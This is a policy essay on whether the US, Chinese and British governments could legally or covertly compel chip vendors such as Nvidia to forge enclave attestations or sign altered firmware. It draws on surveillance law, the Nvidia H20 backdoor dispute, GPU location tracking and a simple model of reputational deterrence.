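Nobody has publicly proved that a state had a backdoor built into a mass-market processor. The closest case in the leaked NSA documents is the agency's Sigint Enabling Project, which cost about $250 million a year and tried to influence the design of commercial products. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the project had found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chip makers or by exploiting flaws. A source also told the newspaper that an American manufacturer had agreed to put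 a backdoor into computer hardware that a foreign target had ordered.

A more specific claim concerns Cavium, an American maker of processors for routers and other network equipment. Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked on the Snowden files as a journalist, wrote in his 2022 doctoral thesis that one of the files listed Cavium as a vendor whose processors the NSA had successfully "enabled". Marvell, which now owns Cavium, said that it does not build backdoors for any government. The document remains unpublished, and "enabled" could mean that the NSA had found a flaw without Cavium's help. If the document were published and its wording were explicit, it might settle whether Cavium cooperated.

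Attackers have also used undocumented hardware in the iPhone, a far more common product. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found that spyware on its employees' iPhones had bypassed a memory protection by using registers in Apple's chips that Apple's own software did not use. Kaspersky suggested that the registers might have been for testing, and did not say who was behind the attack. Russia's security service accused Apple of working with the NSA, which Apple denied. As with Actel, the finding shows that a commercial chip can contain powerful functions unknown to its customers, but it does not show that a government asked for them.

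The lack of proof is some evidence that such backdoors are uncommon, because researchers all over the world study Intel and AMD processors and would become famous for finding one. It is weaker evidence about backdoors in a few selected chips, which those researchers would never receive, and about Nvidia's GPUs, whose firmware outsiders have had less time and opportunity to study. Chinese suspicions about the H20 have so far been neither proved nor disproved publicly. Intelligence services may have had little need to alter processors when they could influence a standard, buy a company or tamper with equipment during shipping.

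In all the established cases, states were trying to read secrets or get into a network. None involved forging a technical report to deceive a treaty partner. China therefore has more direct historical grounds to fear that its own models' weights will be stolen than that an American model will falsely pass verification. But rival states have never used enclaves to provide evidence to each other, so no government has had much reason to forge an enclave's report.

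## What governments can legally compel a vendor to do

A government may be able to order a vendor to help it, without buying the company as the CIA did with Crypto AG. An order to sign altered firmware, issue a false certificate or hand over a key would undermine an enclave. The vendor would also have to keep the order secret, because a rival state that learned of it would stop using the chips. American law could plausibly support such an order if the purpose were to spy on a foreign developer, but it offers no obvious basis for ordering a vendor to fake a test result. China's intelligence law is much less specific and gives companies little chance to resist. Britain has a law designed for secretly ordering companies to change their products, and its government has used it against Apple.

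### American surveillance orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then sends companies written directives without seeking the court's approval for each target. A directive can demand all the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection, provided in a way that keeps the collection secret.

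Only "electronic communication service providers" have to obey directives under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The term previously covered mainly telephone, email and cloud companies. Congress widened it in April 2024 to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is, or may be, used to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The Justice Department promised senators that it would apply the new wording only to the kind of company at issue in an earlier court case, reportedly a data centre operator, but a later administration could abandon that promise.

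Almost any server "may be used" to store communications, so Nvidia's legal position would depend on whether it is a service provider with access to one. A company that sold a chip years ago and has no connection to the machine could reasonably say it is not such a provider. Nvidia's online attestation service and firmware updates make its status less certain, and no published ruling settles the question.

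An order under section 702 would still have to serve the collection of foreign intelligence. Suppose the United States is testing a Chinese model and wants its weights. The developer is a foreigner abroad, and a false certificate might persuade it to send its decryption key to a fake enclave, so government lawyers could argue that the certificate counts as "assistance". That argument would be hard to make when China is testing an American model, because a certificate forged to help the model pass would not collect any intelligence. In 2017 the government told Senator Ron Wyden that it had not yet asked the court to make a company alter its encryption under section 702, which left open whether it could.

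Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) reports that existing directives remain binding until they expire, and that companies that obey them are still protected from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, says the court gave its last approval on 17 March 2026, so the programme can run until March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill.

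A permanent lapse of section 702 would not end the danger, because an older part of FISA, Title I, has no expiry date. Title I requires a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese government laboratory would easily meet that standard. Title I may also apply to a chip vendor more readily than section 702 does, since the court can order help from a carrier, a landlord, a custodian or any "other specified person". But FISA mostly covers surveillance inside the United States. If the test server were in a neutral country, American agencies could spy on it under Executive Order 12333, which gives them no power to compel a company.

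A vendor could challenge a FISA order, though China would probably not find out about it. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center as saying that the FISA court has 30 days to resolve a challenge to a section 702 directive and that refusal can cost a company $250,000 a day. Yahoo challenged an order under section 702's predecessor and lost in 2008, but the public didn't learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013.

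### Apple, the FBI and the order to sign software

The closest American precedent for an order to sign firmware comes from a criminal investigation. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. The phone may have been set to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI could not remove this protection itself because iPhones, like Nvidia's GPUs, run only system software signed by their manufacturer.

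In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of its software that would let the FBI try passcodes without limit. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In a 1977 case about telephone surveillance, the Supreme Court had considered how closely the telephone company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needed its help. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that this was an unreasonable burden, that Congress had never authorised such orders, and that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech.

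The government replied that if Apple preferred less work, it could hand over its source code and signing key instead. No higher court ruled on the dispute, because the FBI found a contractor who could open the phone and withdrew its request in March. A magistrate judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drugs case, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

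The Act would be poorly suited for use against a treaty partner. It supports a court's existing authority, such as a search warrant, and does not give the government a general power to enlist companies in espionage. In the California case, the phone's owner, a county government, had agreed to the search. A court can seal its orders, but the Justice Department pursued this one in public, and Apple could publish its objections.

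In 2013 a judge ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of a small encrypted email service called Lavabit, to surrender the private keys that protected all his customers' connections, and forbade him to discuss the order. The FBI wanted to monitor one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden. Levison first supplied the keys on paper in tiny type, then closed the company after the judge began fining him $5,000 a day. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 because he had not raised his main objections in time, so it never decided whether the government could demand the keys. Surrendering a chip vendor's signing key would expose far more customers than Lavabit had, so the vendor would have a stronger argument that the demand was too burdensome.

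### Letters and production orders

The FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval, and usually forbids the recipient to disclose it. But it can use these letters to demand only limited records from communications companies, such as a subscriber's name and billing details. It cannot use them to require a signature, a key or a change to a product. Recipients can challenge both the demand and the gag in court.

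The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to orders that the government considers necessary for national defence, with fines or prison for wilful refusal. It does not generally forbid companies from disclosing these orders. The Act would help the government get chips quickly, but it is doubtful that it could force a company to make a different product, because the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply.

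In February 2026, however, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the removal of safeguards from the company's AI models. The Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the threat did not lead to a ruling on how far the Act reaches. A vendor that depends on government contracts and export licences might give way to a threat even if it expected to win in court.

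### China's intelligence law and the dispute over its reach

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require the necessary help. The articles don't limit this help to particular companies or kinds of data, though they also don't mention firmware or keys. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days or, in serious cases, prosecuted.

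Chinese officials read the law as a duty to help with lawful work, and point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In March 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not, because this was inconsistent with Chinese law. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun had made a fuller argument in a 2018 declaration that Huawei submitted to American regulators. They concluded that no Chinese law authorises the government to order a manufacturer to plant backdoors.

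Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered in 2019 that the missing authorisation is of little use to a company that cannot stop the state in court. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign critics have read too much into Article 7, which resembles general duties in many other Chinese laws. But he also thinks the wording matters little, because the authorities have many other ways to press a company. Daum's reading makes the statute weaker evidence of a plan to use companies as spies, but on both accounts a Chinese vendor has little protection against a determined security agency.

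The law lets people complain about agencies that exceed their powers, but those complaints go to other authorities. China's courts are under the Communist Party's leadership and do not hear lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. An American government would therefore be prudent to assume that Chinese agencies could get a Chinese vendor to perform any of the three acts, though no public case shows them doing so.

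China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security bodies "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crimes. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised penalties and added a provision on AI but kept this duty. The same law forbids suppliers to install malicious programs in network products, which supports the official position on backdoors. The Cryptography Law of 2019 also bars government departments from making commercial encryption companies disclose source code or similar proprietary information. A vendor could cite that rule to a regulator, but it may have little effect on the security services.

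Chinese rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how such reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

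If a Chinese vendor found a flaw like AMD's microcode error in its own enclave, Chinese officials would know within two days, while American officials relying on the enclave might not hear of it until the fix was ready. The rules could therefore give the vendor's home state access to the enclave through a flaw that later looks like an ordinary mistake, although they do not require the vendor to create a flaw or sign anything false.

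### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister order changes to a telecommunications operator's products through a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to be able to help with future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" it has applied to communications or data. A senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and it lapses after two years unless the minister renews it. The operator must obey and, under section 255, may not disclose even the notice's existence without permission.

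A chip maker would not obviously count as a telecommunications operator, though one that runs online services for British customers might. The government can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if the notice concerns interception or communications data. An order to alter a chip's firmware would probably come under the powers for hacking equipment instead, so the government probably could not enforce it abroad. The government can also give operators in Britain a second kind of notice, the national security notice, and any conduct it requires is lawful for all purposes under Part 9 of the Act.

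In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a technical capability notice. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' cloud storage with keys Apple does not hold. Without the feature, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, Apple keeps a copy of each user's keys and can decrypt the data when it receives a lawful request. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. According to a court filing cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

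Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance. In April 2025, the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the claim secret. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second aimed at British users, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, which is a campaign group with its own claim in the tribunal. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

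The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed, and in February 2026 Britain's information regulator upheld a refusal of this kind. But on 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that Apple had received a notice and rejected the claim that saying so would damage national security (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The trial should take place in the first half of 2027, and the contents of the notice remain secret.

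Official confirmation came 21 months after the first press report, and it depended on leaks and on a company rich enough to sue. Even allied politicians had trouble getting information. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president and attorney general but not to discuss the matter in detail with Congress. A rival state could expect no better treatment. It might notice if a vendor withdrew a feature, as Apple did, but not if the vendor quietly complied.

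| Power | Could it require a false signature or a key? | Duty of silence | Where the vendor can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA section 702 | Perhaps, to collect foreign data, if the vendor is a service provider | Yes | FISA court, in secret |
| FISA Title I | Perhaps, for surveillance inside the United States | Yes | FISA court, in secret |
| All Writs Act | Disputed: one judge ordered signed software, another refused | Only if a judge imposes it | Ordinary federal courts |
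| National security letter | No | Usually | Ordinary federal courts |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Not in general | Ordinary federal courts |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Nothing in the text excludes it | Yes | Complaints to authorities, with no clear route to a court |
| British technical capability notice | Yes, in some forms, if the vendor is a telecommunications operator | Yes | Review by the minister, then the tribunal |

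### Help that needs no order

A government that cannot legally compel a vendor to help can still ask it to. Executive Order 12333 lets US intelligence agencies sign contracts with companies without revealing who is paying, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. Privacy laws restrict what companies may tell the government about their customers, but signing a firmware file discloses no customer information. A false certificate might be fraud against the customer, though a Chinese laboratory would have to prove it in a US court, where the government can withhold evidence as a state secret.

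Infiltration bypasses the vendor's lawyers, and a foreign state can compel an employee to take part. China's intelligence law applies to citizens as well as companies, so Chinese agencies could demand help from a Chinese employee of an American vendor. Limits on what the US government can order would not prevent this.

### A treaty promise not to compel vendors

The two governments could each promise not to make a vendor tamper with test hardware, which would build on general commitments both have already made. In 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by norms that include preventing "harmful hidden functions" in technology, and China's 2020 data security initiative opposes backdoors that companies install to obtain users' data illegally.

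A state willing to forge a test result would also be willing to break this promise, and a gag order would hide the breach. Even promises whose breaches are more visible can be hard to judge. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each said that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. Secret orders to a vendor would be harder to track, because nobody outside the vendor could count them the way FireEye counted intrusions on its customers' networks.

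The promise might be more useful within the home state. Congress could write it into law, barring courts from issuing such orders and voiding any gag order that stopped a vendor from alerting a joint commission. An official who wanted a false certificate would then need employees willing to break the law, whereas today he might persuade them that they were obeying it. American technology companies have fought government orders in court, so this protection would have some value, although Congress could later repeal it. The same law in China would reassure the United States much less, because a Chinese vendor could not count on an independent court to enforce it.

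Some companies regularly publish a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if they receive one. Chip vendors could do the same for treaty hardware. American courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a false statement, and in Britain stopping publication might count as disclosing a notice. A canary also gives no warning if a vendor cooperates willingly or has been infiltrated.

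Because pressure on a vendor may leave no evidence, the governments could instead agree that any certificate or signed firmware for the test hardware that is missing from a public log is a violation. This would apply no matter who asked for it or whether the vendor was willing. An inspector would then only need to find the unlogged signature, without proving that a secret order lay behind it. But neither this rule nor the log would catch a vendor that kept a copy of a chip's secret and used it.

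## The dispute between Washington and Beijing over Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and neither side has published technical evidence that would settle the question. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a rival government will trust an American chip vendor's assurances, although the H20 was not part of any treaty.

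The United States has since grown more suspicious of Nvidia too. In November 2026 the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where their chips are, so that American officials can audit them.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and made it weaker than the H100 to comply with American export rules. Washington still halted sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then promised in July to let them resume. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia later that month.

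In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the CAC gave two grounds: that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "mature". The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to submit documents explaining the risks.

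The first ground concerned a possible future requirement, since Congress had not passed the lawmakers' bill. The second would be serious if it meant that the H20 could be tracked or switched off from abroad, but the CAC did not cite an expert, a firmware version or a repeatable test. It could also mean only that Nvidia knew how to build such functions, which was partly right, since Nvidia had working location software by December 2025.

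Nothing in the quoted statement concerns false attestations, and tracking or remote shutdown would matter little to a single test server.

Nvidia responded in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. It cited the Clipper chip as proof that secret government access weakens a system for everybody. Nvidia distinguished such controls from optional software, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the owner knows about and can refuse. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

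These are good reasons for a company not to want a backdoor, but they are not evidence that a particular chip lacks one. The denial also covers less than a treaty partner would need. Nvidia could certify a false key on an office computer without putting a backdoor, kill switch or spyware into any chip, and its denial about the chips would still be true. The post doesn't discuss the company's signing keys, which are the kind of single point of failure it warns against.

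### How a chip can show where it is

The lawmakers wanted location checks because smugglers were getting restricted chips into China through other countries. One method, ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay.

Suppose a chip registered in Singapore is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from Singapore and the chip's reply would take at least 26 milliseconds in total. Even by radio, at the speed of light, the round trip would take 17 milliseconds. A chip still in Singapore could reply within a millisecond or two, plus the time needed to sign the reply. Nobody can make a distant chip look near, although a slow network can make a chip look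 further away than it is.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

A location check depends on the chip's signature as much as on the timing of its reply. Without the signature, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. If that computer had a copy of the chip's key, it could produce the signature too. A location check therefore has the same root of trust as an enclave. This is acceptable to Washington because it is checking other people's chips with the help of a company under its own authority. China would be in a weaker position if it used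 such checks to confirm that American chips were where the United States had declared them to be.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether they had been illegally diverted. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

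Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, gives the options as inspections of data centres, statements from companies, and pings. An inspector can count chips without adding anything to the hardware, but a ping requires the chip to respond. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the inspection date could move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits.

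The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Foster is right, Nvidia's industry group publicly understated what Nvidia thought its chips could do, and a foreign government would have reason to be cautious about other public statements on the chips' abilities.

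Foster also intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify it before a chip could connect. This is much closer to the remote shutdown that the CAC complained about.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg's Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law. But the final text was not yet public, and Eastland's sources said only that negotiators had changed it very little.

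### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had already built a tool that could meet part of this demand. In December 2025 it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets owners of large numbers of GPUs monitor the chips' temperature, power use and faults. Installation was optional. Wccftech, citing a company statement, reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was operating in.

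According to an Nvidia technical post, the tool checks a chip's identity using an agent, a small program on the server that requests an attestation report from the GPU and sends it to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The check runs daily or whenever the owner asks.

Fleet Intelligence therefore relies on the same root, online service and reference values that a verifier would ordinarily use for an enclave, but it does not require an enclave. According to Nvidia's installation guide, attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. Owners of Hopper chips can use only the tool's other features. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so Fleet Intelligence could not have attested the product at the centre of China's complaint.

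Nvidia has published much less about how the tool establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays. The technical post doesn't explain whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If only the agent signs it, a dishonest operator could run the agent on a server in Singapore and have it fetch genuine identity reports from a GPU in Shenzhen. The GPU would pass the identity check, and the delay would show only where the server was.

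Nvidia publishes the source code of the tool's agent and describes the agent as read-only, so it should be unable to change a server's settings or switch off a chip. The owner can also remove it with a single command. The tool is therefore hardly a hidden backdoor, but it is only partly open, because the agent relies on another Nvidia package that is labelled proprietary and the data goes to a service that Nvidia runs.

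On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had until then treated as purely voluntary. The providers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse.

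The decision blurs the distinction that Nvidia relied on in its 2025 denial. Customers can still see the software, but a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer freely decline it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that the company had resisted tracking proposals by saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products". That statement may still be accurate, because this tracking isn't secret.

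| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it could do | Could the owner refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the CAC suspected in the H20 | No public technical evidence, and Nvidia denies them | Locate a chip or shut it down | Not if they were hidden |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and due to become compulsory for non-US neoclouds | Report a chip's identity, condition and location | Yes, except for those neoclouds |
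| Chip Security Act | In the final defence bill, awaiting passage | Detect chips that somebody has diverted | No, but the check might be a visit by an inspector |
| Foster's licensing proposal | Announced for 2027 | Prevent an unlicensed chip from connecting | No |

### Consequences for a test server abroad

These rules could unintentionally affect a treaty test. If the two governments rented their server from a neocloud in a third country, Nvidia's requirement could apply to it. The agent sends information about power and activity to Nvidia almost in real time, which is impossible on a server with no network connection. A connected server would give an American company a running record of how heavily a Chinese model was using it. The governments would need an exemption or their own server.

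Washington is also limiting where Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence bill, contains similar provisions. According to Eastland, the November rule is a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters that could train advanced models, so a single server for testing might be too small to matter. But if a Chinese developer sent its model to an Nvidia server abroad, this would look much like what Congress wants to stop, so the treaty would have to permit it expressly.

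Even the choice of a neutral host may need American consent. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that on 17 November the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping to those three countries and Indonesia.

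### The affair around Jensen Huang

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, and he resigned four days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump had lobbied the directors.

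There is little public evidence about Alice Huang, and American officials differ in how they describe it. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that officials said she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, a weaker claim than that she worked for one. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion and that the FBI was still investigating. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded and an attempt to smear Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

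Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, had never given her confidential information, and had never received a government warning about her. Several members of Congress doubted him. One of them, Representative Gregory Meeks, said Nvidia's general counsel had testified that she asked for a job handling the company's government relations in China, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned the day before. If she was working for Chinese intelligence, the request would fit an attempt to place somebody inside the vendor, though that job probably wouldn't give her access to the signing keys.

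When the board reinstated Huang, it said input from senior US officials had made it confident that his return posed "no national security risk". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) notes that the board did not name the officials. The board was judging Huang's return, not the company's keys or firmware. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that an independent investigation is still examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

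The published allegations concern smuggled chips and access to the chief executive, so they are not evidence that anyone has compromised Nvidia's attestations. They still give a treaty partner reason to care how many people must approve a signature. A chief executive probably could not copy a key out of a security module by himself, but he could appoint the people who run the module or overrule those who objected to an unusual request.

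If the suspicions were true, the United States would have more immediate reason to worry, since stolen keys could be used against its own tests. But the way the affair ended also gives Beijing reason to worry. The president pressed a private company to restore its chief executive, and the directors relied on their government's advice about whether he was safe. A week later, Nvidia announced a new vice president for global intelligence, whose team has government experience and will deal with the American intelligence community.

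The Senate hearing gave China further material. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott telling Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable". Huang said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted that phrase in its headline, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

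### Security fears and industrial policy

Beijing's suspicion has a firmer basis now than it had in July 2025. Nvidia has built location software on the same attestation system that would be used to verify an enclave, and is making some customers use the software for American audits. Nvidia will therefore use its control over chip identities to enforce US policy, at least when it can do so openly. Secretly signing a false certificate would be a much larger step, because Nvidia would have to deceive its customers and would need a better legal justification than export control.

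The accusation also suited China's industrial policy, which aims to replace American chips with Chinese ones. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then began to discourage purchases of the H20. In September the newspaper reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

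The rule against foreign AI chips covers all of them, which suggests that the H20's supposed backdoor was not the main reason for it. Beijing's treatment of the more powerful H200 also suggests this. In January 2026, Reuters reported first that Chinese customs officers had been turning the H200 away, then that the government had approved purchases by several large companies. Nobody announced a security finding that would explain either decision.

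Still, a government that sincerely distrusted American hardware might act much the same way. It would start with state-funded data centres, tolerate some risk in commercial ones while Chinese chips were scarce, and keep any flaw it found secret so that it could exploit it. Dependence is also a security problem in itself, because the United States can cut off sales without a switch inside the chip, as it did with the H20 in April 2025 through a licensing rule.

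The behaviour of Chinese companies is slightly more informative. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although none had shipped. These firms evidently didn't think the chips too dangerous for training and running their own models. But they would operate the chips in their own data centres, behind their own network defences, and would not rely on Nvidia's signature to verify claims about someone else's model.

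Beijing's likely response to a treaty depends on which explanation is right. If its objection is mainly industrial, it might well accept a few Nvidia servers for testing, because they would take little business from Chinese chip makers. If it fears American control, it would object more strongly to a test server than to an ordinary data centre, because China would be handing over its most valuable weights or accepting an American result on the word of a company that Washington can pressure. China could help distinguish the two explanations by stating what evidence about the H20 would have satisfied it. The summons demanded documents, but the part that TRT World quotes sets no standard for judging them.

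## Whether a vendor's reputation deters cheating

A chip vendor caught forging attestations for its government could lose customers worldwide, so it might refuse an order to forge them or fight it in court. Nvidia made a similar point when it denied having backdoors in its chips, warning that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

The argument is strong because it relies on the company's self-interest rather than its honesty or its home state's laws. The keys that authenticate a treaty test server also authenticate enclaves at banks, hospitals and cloud companies, and one proven forgery would give all of them reason to doubt their own attestations. The vendor would bear most of the loss from a forged report even though its home state would get most of the benefit, and an ordinary bribe could hardly cover that loss. The NSA's contract with RSA Security was worth $10 million.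 Nvidia now takes in that much about every 11 minutes, based on the quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

### A simple model

Suppose a government asks a vendor to forge an attestation. If the vendor cares only about money, it complies when

G + R > p × L

Here G is what the vendor gains by complying, R is the penalty for refusing, p is the probability that the forgery becomes public, and L is the vendor's loss if it does.

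As an illustration, suppose the government offers contracts worth $100 million and threatens penalties of $800 million, so G + R is $0.9 billion. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) put Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion, so a lasting fall of 2% would cost its shareholders $90 billion. The vendor should then refuse whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is above 1%.

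| Request | G + R | p | L | p × L | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered firmware for many customers | $0.9 billion | 5% | $90 billion | $4.5 billion | Refuse |
| One false certificate | $0.9 billion | 0.2% | $90 billion | $0.18 billion | Comply |
| Tampered firmware, with the state covering 90% of the loss | $0.9 billion | 5% | $9 billion | $0.45 billion | Comply |
| Tampered firmware, with a $10 billion penalty for refusing | $10.1 billion | 5% | $90 billion | $4.5 billion | Comply |

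The potential loss is by far the largest sum in the table, but the probability of exposure usually determines whether reputation deters cheating. That probability could easily be a hundred times higher for firmware that researchers everywhere can download than for a certificate that only a few people ever see. The government can also choose the method of cheating, and would prefer one that is hard to detect.

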